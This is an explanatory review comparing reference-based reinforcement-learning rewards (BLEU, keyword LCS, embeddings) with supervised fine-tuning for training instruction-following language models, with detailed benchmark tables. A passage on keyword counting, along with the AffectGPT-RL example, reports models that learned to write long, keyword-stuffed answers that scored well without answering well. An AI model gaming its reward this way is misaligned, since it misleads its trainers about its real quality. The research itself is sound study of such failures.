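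They started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Llama was too weak at chat to learn well from GRPO, so they first gave it one pass of SFT on the whole pool. Llama had therefore already trained once on the references for the hard prompts before the comparison began. They skipped this step for the Qwen models because it made the GRPO results worse.

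Each model was then trained with each method for one pass over the 5,000 hard prompts. The GRPO runs sampled eight rollouts per prompt and used one of three rewards: BLEU, the score from the 8-billion-parameter reward model, or, for the Qwen models only, a random number.

The evaluation used four benchmarks: MT-Bench (80 multi-turn questions), two versions of ArenaHard (500 difficult user requests each), and WildBench (1,024 requests). GPT-4.1 mini judged all the responses. The table shows the average over the four benchmarks, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows scores for the developers' own instruction-following versions, which had far more training.

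| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, SFT on the pool) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward (BLEUBERI) | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developers' version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEUBERI scores 1.3 and 2.4 points below the reward model on the Qwen models and 0.6 points above it on Llama. The choice of prompts doesn't seem to have held the reward model back much. When Chang and colleagues instead selected hard prompts by the reward model's own scores, the reward model's results were about the same on the Qwen models and lower on Llama. A simple count of matching phrases can therefore replace most of what this reward model contributed. It is also faster to compute, taking about 5 milliseconds per response compared with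 39 for the reward model.

BLEUBERI scores 4.6 points higher than SFT on the larger Qwen model and 1.6 points higher on the smaller one, but 1.0 point lower on Llama. On this evidence alone, reinforcement learning seems to have helped the Qwen models more than SFT did.

### SFT with the same number of updates

One pass over the prompts means very different amounts of training for the two methods. Both used batches of 32 responses. For SFT, a batch contained the references for 32 prompts, so one pass took about 156 updates. A GRPO batch contained eight rollouts for each of only four prompts, so one pass took 1,250. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues extended SFT to 1,250 updates as well:

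| Model and training | MT-Bench | ArenaHard v1 | ArenaHard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 72.1 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| BLEUBERI | 70.8 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
| Reward model | 76.8 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 45.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | | | |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 66.9 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 62.7 | 37.7 |
| BLEUBERI | 64.5 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
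| Reward model | 67.8 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 59.2 | 36.2 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 51.9 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 60.4 | 32.1 |
| BLEUBERI | 56.8 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 59.5 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 57.1 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 57.8 | 31.6 |

The longer SFT run erases BLEUBERI's lead, scoring higher on every benchmark for both Qwen models and on three of the four for Llama. It also beats the reward model on every benchmark except MT-Bench, which has by far the fewest questions. The tables have no error bars, so small gaps such as the 1.2-point difference on Qwen2.5-7B could be chance. The 3.9-point difference on Qwen2.5-3B is harder to attribute to chance. SFT improved that model about twice as much as BLEUBERI did.

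Llama is the exception, because longer SFT lowered its average from 33.2 to 32.1. Nearly all of the loss was on MT-Bench. Llama had already trained on these references during its preparation, so eight more passes may have added little.

Both methods used the same batch size and number of updates, so each trained on 40,000 responses, or eight per prompt. (The appendix describes the longer run as nine passes over the data, but 1,250 batches of 32 make eight passes over 5,000 prompts.) Each reference served as a target eight times in SFT and was used to score eight rollouts in GRPO.

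GRPO and SFT also differed in other ways. GRPO had to generate 40,000 responses, so it almost certainly used more computing time. It also learned from a much wider variety of text, since SFT repeated the same 5,000 references. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was five times as high for SFT, and Chang and colleagues did not tune such settings extensively for either method. They also chose hard prompts because those suited BLEUBERI, and did not test which prompts suited SFT.

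Chang and colleagues conclude that no comparison between GRPO and SFT can be strictly fair, because the two methods optimize in fundamentally different ways. They describe BLEUBERI as still largely competitive with the longer SFT runs. The longer run is still a much better baseline than the one-pass run for deciding whether reinforcement learning was necessary. It had as many updates as BLEUBERI and probably used less compute, so its scores can't be explained by more training or compute. The one-pass run had an eighth of the updates, and its lower scores on the Qwen models largely reflect too little training. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* reports that BLEU also did worse than SFT in a later test with 10,000 shared prompts, averaging 31.6 against 36.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

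### Training with random rewards

Random rewards are worth testing because they have produced large gains elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Random rewards raised the model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo 2, another open model, improved little or got worse.

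Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains. GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move may amplify a behavior the model already had, in this case code-like reasoning. The model may also have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers reject the first explanation and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

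Chang and colleagues found no such effect on general instructions. A random reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 1.0 point and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 4.3, whereas BLEU raised them by 10.3 and 3.7. The improvement therefore depended on information in the reward. This control serves the same purpose as the constant reward in the translation experiments. However, the information came from the references, which were also available to SFT.

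### Hard prompts

The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on four sets of 1,000 prompts. The average score was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones, 38.8 with ones of medium difficulty and 33.4 with the easiest. The model scored 34.3 before this training, so the easiest prompts lowered its score, although the appendix describes an improvement in every case.

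A plausible reason is that the untrained model often fails on hard prompts in obvious ways. In one example, it answered a request for headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise about fruit, partly in Korean. If some rollouts in a group address the request and others don't, even a crude score can rank them correctly. On an easy prompt, all eight rollouts may already resemble the reference. Differences in BLEU then mostly reflect wording, but they still produce full-sized updates because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

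The run on the 1,000 hardest prompts also provides the best evidence for BLEUBERI. It averaged 45.3, slightly above the 44.6 from training on all 5,000 prompts and close to the 45.8 from the long SFT run. If the batches were the same as in the main experiment, the run took only 250 updates. One pass of SFT over 5,000 prompts took 156 updates and reached 40.0. The model may therefore have learned faster from each reference with reinforcement learning than with SFT.

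Confirming this would require running SFT on the same 1,000 prompts for 250 updates, which Chang and colleagues do not report doing. The hardest prompts might be unusually useful for SFT as well, since the model has the most to learn from their references. A gain in speed also would not reduce the number of references a team needs, because finding the 1,000 hardest prompts this way takes references for all 50,000.

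### The source of the references

Chang and colleagues also varied who wrote the references, again with Qwen2.5-7B and the 1,000 hardest prompts. GRPO with the reward model averaged 44.1 on these prompts.

| References for the BLEU reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (partly human) | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
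| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The mixed references that came with Tulu 3 worked best, even better than five references per prompt. References written by a stronger model did not reliably produce a better trained model. Those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, worked nearly as well as those from Claude, while Gemini's barely changed the trained model's performance.

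Length is a likely reason for Gemini's poor result. Its references averaged about 670 tokens, but the training program cut off rollouts at 512. Most rollouts could not reach the length of the reference, so the brevity penalty lowered their scores even when they used all 512 tokens. The reward would then have pushed the model toward long, truncated answers.

A reward's agreement with human preferences was a weak guide to training results. Across the five models that supplied single references, the correlation between the two was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but a correlation of that size among five points could easily be chance. The average of BLEU and the reward model's score also agreed with people more often than either one did, yet training with it gave 43.9, less than training with BLEU alone.

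BERTScore is an embedding reward that compares the words of two texts using vectors that represent their meaning in context. With five references per prompt, it averaged 44.2, the same as BLEU. A combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, averaged 41.6. Rewarding paraphrases therefore had no visible advantage here, perhaps because the reward mainly had to separate relevant answers from irrelevant ones.

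Chang and colleagues did not run SFT on these alternative sets of references, so it is unclear whether poor references harm GRPO less than SFT. If they do, that would be a practical reason to prefer GRPO.

### Reasoning before the answer

Unlike SFT on bare answers, reinforcement learning can give a model practice in reasoning before it responds. If that practice improves the model, SFT on the same references could hardly produce the same improvement.

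For the 1,000 hardest prompts, Chang and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts, added a reward for keeping to that format, and computed BLEU on the answer alone. The average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, and the score on the newer version of ArenaHard fell from 13.3 to 2.7.

They note that this fits earlier research, in which a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. But the test used only one model, and the longer responses took so much memory that the researchers halved the batch size. BLEU may also be a poor reward for training reasoning, because reasoning can improve the substance of an answer without bringing its wording closer to the reference.

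### How the outputs differ from those of SFT

Two methods can have similar benchmark scores and still produce different kinds of text. This table gives the average length of responses on the four benchmarks and the rate at which they repeated phrases of one to four words:

| | SFT | BLEUBERI | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: tokens | 947 | 686 | 554 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: repetition | 20.1% | 15.5% | 13.2% |
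| Qwen2.5-3B: tokens | 1,260 | 922 | 701 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: repetition | 22.6% | 19.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | 675 | 578 | 764 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: repetition | 17.4% | 18.9% | 16.0% |

BLEUBERI's responses were shorter than SFT's for all three models and less repetitive for the Qwen models, but not for Llama. They also used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, more often than SFT's. For Qwen2.5-7B, 71% of BLEUBERI's responses used it, compared with 48% for SFT and 91% for GRPO with the reward model. Since LLM judges can favor formatted text, this may have helped both GRPO methods in the benchmarks.

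Chang and colleagues do not state whether the SFT responses came from the one-pass run or the longer one. The label matches the main table, which suggests the one-pass run. If so, the comparison has the same flaw as that table. After only 156 updates, a model may ramble because it hasn't learned when to stop, and more SFT might fix that. The same doubt applies to the difference in creative writing. On WildBench's creative tasks, BLEUBERI scored 66.7 and SFT 60.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the gap disappeared on Llama, where SFT scored 66.8 and BLEUBERI 66.4.

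For factual accuracy, Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a program that splits a response into separate claims and checks each against web search results. Its score combines precision, the share of claims that the search supports, with recall, which is highest when the number of supported claims reaches a target. They tested the Qwen2.5-7B models on three sets of questions:

| Questions | SFT | BLEUBERI | Reward model |
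|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 54.2 | 50.5 |

BLEUBERI scored higher than SFT on all three datasets. On FreshQA, much of the gap came from recall, since the SFT responses averaged only 87 tokens, against 125 for BLEUBERI. But BLEUBERI also had the highest precision on every dataset, beating SFT by 6.7 points on FreshQA, 2.3 on LongFact and 1.0 on AskHistorians. The longer SFT run might narrow these gaps, but they are the most useful difference in the experiments.

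A response can get a high VeriScore without answering the question correctly. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka and wrote as if she were alive in 2023, although she had died in 2022. The program rejected the claims that she was 120 or still alive that year, but in each response it accepted at least one claim that she was the oldest living person. It also gave BLEUBERI's response credit for many side remarks, such as the claim that she had lived through both world wars, and it counted the remark about each war twice because the wording differed slightly.

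The responses' opening words are clearer evidence that BLEUBERI does something other than imitate its references. After BLEUBERI training, the Qwen2.5-3B model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", and the 7B model 27.1%. Fewer than 1% of the references contained this opener, and the untrained models rarely used it. After training with the reward model, the most common opener was "Sure!", at 70.6% for the 3B model and 35.2% for the 7B model. Responses from the SFT and untrained models often began with "To", as in "To address your query".

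SFT on these references would probably not have taught the model to open with "Certainly!", and BLEU gives almost no credit for it. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's original training. GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so training could make a rare opener common if helpful responses began with it slightly more often than unhelpful ones. This differs from SFT, but it is a side effect of the method with no obvious benefit to the reader.

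### The human comparison

Every benchmark score above comes from one LLM judge, so Chang and colleagues also asked two people to compare responses from the Qwen2.5-7B models. Both were co-authors, but they had not helped set up the task or seen the outputs beforehand. They read 120 pairs, 30 from each benchmark, with one response from BLEUBERI and one from the model trained with the reward model. The pairs were in random order without labels, and the researchers had removed openers such as "Certainly!" that would have revealed which model wrote each response.

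One annotator judged BLEUBERI's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's response in the other 47.5%. In the 63 pairs where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This supports the claim that BLEU can stand in for a reward model, though the sample was small and the two annotators often disagreed. Neither annotator read any responses from an SFT model, so no human checked the LLM judge's higher scores for the longer SFT run or BLEUBERI's apparent advantages in repetition and factual accuracy.

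## Rewarding key phrases and style taken from the reference

BLEU gives a matching filler phrase as much credit as a matching fact. Yuxin Jiang and colleagues at Huawei tried to avoid this by rewarding only key phrases and a few measurable features of style. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (January 2026) describes their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards). RLVRR scored higher than SFT on the same prompts for all three models on which they compared the two, while BLEU scored lower than SFT.

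### The content reward

Before training, GPT-4o-mini generates a list of key points from each question that a good answer must address. It then extracts keywords of one or two words for each key point from the reference answer. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference on average. During training, a simple program searches each rollout for these keywords and records every occurrence in order.

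The score depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of items that occurs in both lists in the same order, with or without other items in between. For a rollout $y$ and a reference $y^*$, the content reward is

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K^m_{y^*},K^m_y)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K^m_{y^*}),\text{len}(K^m_y)\big)}$$

where $M$ is the number of key points, and $K^m_{y^*}$ and $K^m_y$ are the lists of keywords for key point $m$ found in the reference and in the rollout.

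Suppose the reference is "Keep the pot in a sunny window for six hours a day. Water when the soil is dry, and let the pot drain. Pinch off the flowers." The rollout is "Choose a sunny window. The soil should drain well, so water only when the soil is dry. Pinch off any flowers."

| Key point | Keywords in the reference | Keywords in the rollout | LCS | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | sunny window, six hours | sunny window | 1 | 1/2 |
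| Water | soil, dry, drain | soil, drain, soil, dry | 2 | 2/4 |
| Pruning | pinch, flowers | pinch, flowers | 2 | 2/2 |

The content reward is the average of the three scores, about 0.67. The watering advice is sound but loses half its credit because it mentions drainage first and repeats "soil". A rollout that recommended "a bright spot facing south" would score zero for light. So the reward still depends on exact wording, but on far fewer words than BLEU does.

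Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt and counted the best match for each key point, so the reward penalizes different wording somewhat less.

### The style reward

GPT-4o-mini also writes three to six short Python functions for each reference. Each function checks whether a response resembles the reference in some measurable way, such as its length, number of paragraphs, or use of lists and headings. GPT-4o-mini gives each check a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The style reward is the total weight of the checks that the rollout passes:

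$$r_s=\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\cdot\text{check}_n(y)$$

If the basil rollout passes a length check worth 0.4 and a paragraph check worth 0.3 but fails a formatting check worth 0.3, its style reward is 0.7. The final reward is the plain average of the content and style rewards, here about 0.68.

RLVRR uses the language model only before training. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this costs $21.36 for 10,000 prompts, including two extra references per prompt. Each training step took 0.7% longer with RLVRR than with random rewards, and 8.3% longer with a reward model.

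### Results on 10,000 prompts

The researchers drew 10,000 training prompts at random from a set of 100,000 with answers by GPT-4o-mini. GRPO made one pass over these prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. SFT made three passes over them, and a separate SFT run used all 100,000.

The table shows averages over five benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey explicit instructions about wording and format, and FollowBench tests increasingly strict constraints using both rules and an LLM judge. Each result is the mean of three runs. The Qwen models were base models, while the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions.

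| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, probability reward | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

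RLVRR beats SFT on the same prompts by 3.2 to 4.4 points and the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5. RLPR, the probability reward here, beats SFT by less than a point on every model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found rewards of this type close to SFT on long answers, measured by the probability of the reference.

In the comparison with 100,000 examples, RLVRR leads by only 0.6 points on the smallest model and by at most 1.5 on any model. At the price the researchers paid for their extra references, another 90,000 would cost about $37. RLVRR's saving in data is therefore worth little when a cheap model writes the answers, though it would be worth far more if people had to write them.

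As a side effect, the larger SFT run lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The 3B model fell from 66.8 to 60.4 and the 7B model from 74.2 to 70.9, while RLVRR raised both scores by about a point. SFT on 10,000 examples changed the scores little, to 66.1 and 75.2, so the drop seems to come from the amount of SFT rather than from SFT itself.

### Why BLEU fell behind SFT

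In the main table that Chang and colleagues published in 2025, BLEU beat SFT on both Qwen models. Here it loses by 2.9 points on the 3B model and 4.7 on the 7B model. The two experiments differ in almost every part of the setup:

| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU scores | 10,000 chosen at random |
| References | 45% by people, the rest by models; at most 512 tokens | all by GPT-4o-mini |
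| SFT | 156 updates, or 1,250 in the longer run | three passes, about 234 updates |
| SFT learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| GRPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Longest rollout | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Benchmarks | MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, WildBench | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, IFEval, FollowBench |

Much of the apparent reversal probably comes from the SFT budget. SFT also overtook BLEU on both Qwen models in the 2025 study once it had as many updates as GRPO. Jiang and colleagues trained SFT for three passes at four times the learning rate, so their baseline is closer to that longer run than to the one-pass run. On this reading, the two studies largely agree.

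The choice of prompts also put BLEU at a disadvantage, because in the 2025 experiments BLEU had done 4.6 points worse with random prompts than with the hardest ones.

The effect of the reference writer is harder to judge. The extra references that GPT-4o-mini wrote for RLVRR averaged 652 tokens, about as long as the Gemini references that worked so badly for BLEU in 2025. RLVRR allowed rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens, so truncation is less likely to be a problem. But longer references add more to SFT's training signal than to GRPO's, which would favor SFT.

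GRPO may also have had too little training. Its learning rate was half that of the 2025 study, and one pass with a batch size of 128 is about 625 updates if the batch size refers to rollouts, or only 78 if it refers to prompts. Training with the reward model beat SFT under the same settings, so this much training was enough for a clearer reward, but a noisier one might need more.

The new benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. Both studies used the first version of Arena-Hard with the same judge and the same opponent model, and on the 7B model SFT leads BLEU there by 53.2 to 44.1. (On the 3B model the lead is only 27.3 to 26.6.)

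Training Llama with BLEU as the reward raised its Arena-Hard score from 34.3 to 39.6 but lowered its IFEval score from 76.8 to 69.2 and its FollowBench score from 54.2 to 49.8. A model that already follows instructions can apparently lose some of that skill when it is rewarded for matching phrases from one particular answer.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that BLEU's gains on base models are less specific to the references than they seem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, using an answer checker as the reward. Its average on the open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 22.6, almost as high as the 23.8 it reached with BLEU on open-ended prompts. Random rewards gave only 11.0, so the reward has to carry some information. But much of what this model learned from BLEU may just have been to answer the question in an orderly way, which it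 could also learn from mathematics.

### Where RLVRR's advantage comes from

Jiang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-3B with parts of the reward changed or removed. SFT is included here for comparison.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference per prompt instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords extracted without listing key points first | 30.2 |
| Style checks without weights | 29.9 |
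| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen by TF-IDF | 27.4 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| SFT on the same prompts | 26.7 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Keywords merely counted | 17.8 |

RLVRR still scores 30.7 with a single reference per prompt, the same number SFT saw, so the full method's use of three references doesn't explain the gap between it and SFT.

The choice of keywords matters much more. RLVRR's lead over SFT nearly disappeared when Jiang and colleagues chose keywords with TF-IDF, a formula that picks words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, or at random after removing very common words. Most of the lead therefore depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgment about which words in the reference are important, and SFT never received that information. A fairer baseline would include it, for example by giving keyword tokens more weight in the SFT loss. The researchers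 did not test this, so their results can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of knowing what matters in each reference.

The content and style rewards also help on different benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.0 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 45.0 |
| RLVRR without the style reward | 19.6 | 28.5 | 36.6 | 50.1 |
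| Full RLVRR | 23.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |

With the content reward alone, the model does about as well as SFT on the two benchmarks where an LLM judge compares whole answers. Adding the style reward raises scores on those two by 4.1 and 6.8 points, but by only 1.1 on each of the other benchmarks. Part of this gain may reflect presentation rather than substance.

The IFEval result is more convincing because a program does the scoring. Nearly all of the improvement over SFT remains without the style checks, which could have given the model practice for this test because both check the text mechanically. SFT reaches only 35.9 with 100,000 examples. It isn't obvious why rewarding keywords should make a model better at following instructions about format, but this is a real difference from SFT that neither judge bias nor the style reward can easily explain.

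The same experiments offer some evidence on whether weak references harm GRPO less than SFT, which the 2025 study left open. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o-mini as the writer of the references, SFT fell from 26.7 to 24.8 and RLVRR from 31.1 to 28.9, a loss of about two points each. Llama also wrote the keywords and style checks in that run, so weaker references may not explain all of RLVRR's drop, but there is no sign that RLVRR tolerates them better than SFT does.

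### What happens when a program merely counts keywords

A small change to the content reward produced the lowest score in these experiments. Instead of using the LCS, the program calculated the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the rollout. The average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly lower than with no content reward.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of information about order and to reward hacking, in which the model scored well without answering well. It wrote very long responses, which were likely to contain more of the keywords. In the basil example, simple counting gives the rollout six keywords out of seven, or 0.86, and gives full marks to any rambling text that includes all seven.

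The LCS score discourages this because its denominator grows when keywords recur. Reciting the three water keywords twice in the right order would give an LCS of 3 and a list of 6 keywords, so the score would be 3/6, or 0.5. Long answers tend to repeat their main terms, so they usually lose credit. However, filler that contains no keywords doesn't lower the LCS score, and only the length check in the style reward discourages it. That check was not enough to prevent the collapse when the program only counted keywords.

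*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes the same failure in a model that names the emotions a person expresses. The reward compared the model's emotion words with those in the reference and disregarded synonyms, so an extra word was not penalized and might produce a match. The model learned to write long answers full of emotion words. The researchers then penalized answers longer than the reference. For a reference of length 4 and an answer of length 8, their three formulas give factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.67. The formula that gives 0.5 divides the reference's length by the answer's, much as the LCS score divides by the length of the longer keyword list.

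Even with the LCS, a keyword reward cannot distinguish a false statement from a true one if both use the right words. For example, "Facebook did not change its name to Meta Platforms" contains the same company names as the true statement. Jiang and colleagues show one example about this name change, in which the models trained with BLEU and with the reward model both wrongly denied it. The SFT model gave a correct one-sentence answer, and the RLVRR model gave a correct and fuller one. They chose the example themselves, and it shows only that the RLVRR model avoided the problem in that case.

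### Evidence that RLVRR does more than imitate

To find out whether the two methods learn different things, Jiang and colleagues compared the models' responses with the references on 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 held-out prompts. SFT had the higher BLEU score on the training prompts, but its advantage disappeared and even reversed on the held-out ones. Similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings, followed the same pattern:

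| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| RLVRR | 0.84 | 0.78 |

SFT evidently memorized some of its references, which RLVRR could hardly do, since it never trained on their text. But SFT trained on each reference three times, and a run with fewer passes or more varied prompts might memorize less. The held-out difference of 0.02 is also small. These measurements suggest that RLVRR generalizes a little better than this particular SFT run, but they don't establish how much of the benchmark gain comes from better generalization.

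The evidence on diversity is weaker still. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt and measured how much they overlapped using Self-BLEU, where lower scores mean more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and the developers' instruction-following version of the model 23.7. Training toward a reference did not make the responses unusually uniform, but RLVRR's responses were no more varied than the reward model's.

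A more informative experiment used the trained model as a source of new references. Jiang and colleagues took the untrained Qwen2.5-3B and ran SFT on responses from the RLVRR model:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses from the SFT model | 25.0 |
| SFT on the original references | 26.7 |
| SFT on responses from the RLVRR model | 29.2 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 |

The responses of a 3B model thus worked better as training targets than those of GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model that wrote the original references. A model may learn more easily from text written by its own family, but responses from the SFT model gave the worst result, so something in the RLVRR training must also have improved the text.

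RLVRR leads ordinary SFT by 4.4 points, and SFT on the RLVRR model's responses recovers 2.5 of them. This is the best evidence in the paper that reinforcement learning produced something the references did not directly offer, but it also shows that SFT can capture more than half of the benefit. Sampling several responses from an SFT model, scoring them with the RLVRR reward, and running SFT on the best ones might do the same with less compute and no reinforcement learning. If that also scored about 29, the gain would be due mainly to the reward. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

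### Other tests of overlap rewards in 2026

Later experiments have mostly used BLEU as a baseline to beat. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. They found that rewards containing BLEU consistently made outputs less similar in meaning to the reference, and they argue that BLEU brings back some of the rigidity of SFT. This measure probably favored their preferred reward, which uses embeddings to score similarity in meaning. Even so, researchers designed BLEU for translation, so a poor result there is a bad sign for freer kinds of text.

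Some researchers use word overlap to supplement another reward. *LambdaPO* (2026) adds ROUGE-L, which applies the LCS to all the words of a text rather than to selected keywords, to the usual right-or-wrong reward for reasoning problems. The addition is meant to give a solution that fails at the last step more credit than one that makes no sense. This could help when every rollout in a group is wrong and GRPO would otherwise have no signal, but it favors solutions worded like the reference over equally valid ones that take another route.

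In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge instead of measuring overlap. The judge reads the reference and decides which of two responses is better. They report that this works better for training than BLEU or BERTScore. They first ran SFT on references written by DeepSeek-V3, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The model being trained was also the judge.

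The complete procedure scored an average of 20.2 points higher than the SFT stage alone on AlpacaEval and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, far larger gains over SFT than RLVRR's. But the same procedure with a judge that did not see the references scored only 5.3 and 3.6 points lower, so about three quarters of the improvement came from preference training without a reference in the judge's prompt. Shi and colleagues also found that the SFT stage alone beat DPO with a strong reward model.

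## Embedding similarity and learned similarity scorers

Embedding rewards, unlike overlap rewards, can credit a good paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. Some researchers train a small network on quality ratings to score a response against the reference. Two groups that used such rewards also ran SFT on all their references. In one study SFT ranked near last, and in the other it did better than training with the reward at translation but worse at writing headlines.

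### Cosine similarity and BERTScore

An embedding model turns a text into a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual reward is the cosine of the angle between the rollout's vector $u$ and the reference's vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1.

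One vector for a whole text loses detail. The metric introduced in *BERTScore* (2019) instead gives every token its own vector, which depends on the surrounding words. It matches each reference token to the most similar token in the response and averages these similarities to get recall. Precision is the same calculation from the response's side. The cosines in this example are invented:

| | earth | has | dried | out |
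|---|---|---|---|---|
| soil | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| feels | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| dry | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Averaging the best match in each row gives a recall of (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.73, and averaging the best match in each column gives a precision of 0.65. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.69, even though the two phrases share no words.

Raw cosine similarities tend to be high for any two texts of the same kind. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the rollout's similarity to an average explanation from its similarity to the reference. The subtracted term varies between rollouts, so GRPO does not cancel it as it would a constant, and generic rollouts get lower rewards. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same formula to reward consensus statements that keep their meaning when someone tries to manipulate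 the model.

### Negations and wrong numbers

For the earlier reference, "Water the basil when the soil feels dry to the touch", BLEU gives zero to the paraphrase "Give it a drink once its earth has dried out" but about 0.90 to the contradiction "Never water the basil when the soil feels dry to the touch". An embedding reward can give the paraphrase the high score it deserves, but it often scores the contradiction highly too.

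In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), GTE-large, a widely used embedding model, scored sentences by their similarity to a reference answer. The negation of that answer scored second highest, behind only the conclusion of the language model's response. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) treats this insensitivity to negation as a general weakness of embedding models and proposes a correction.

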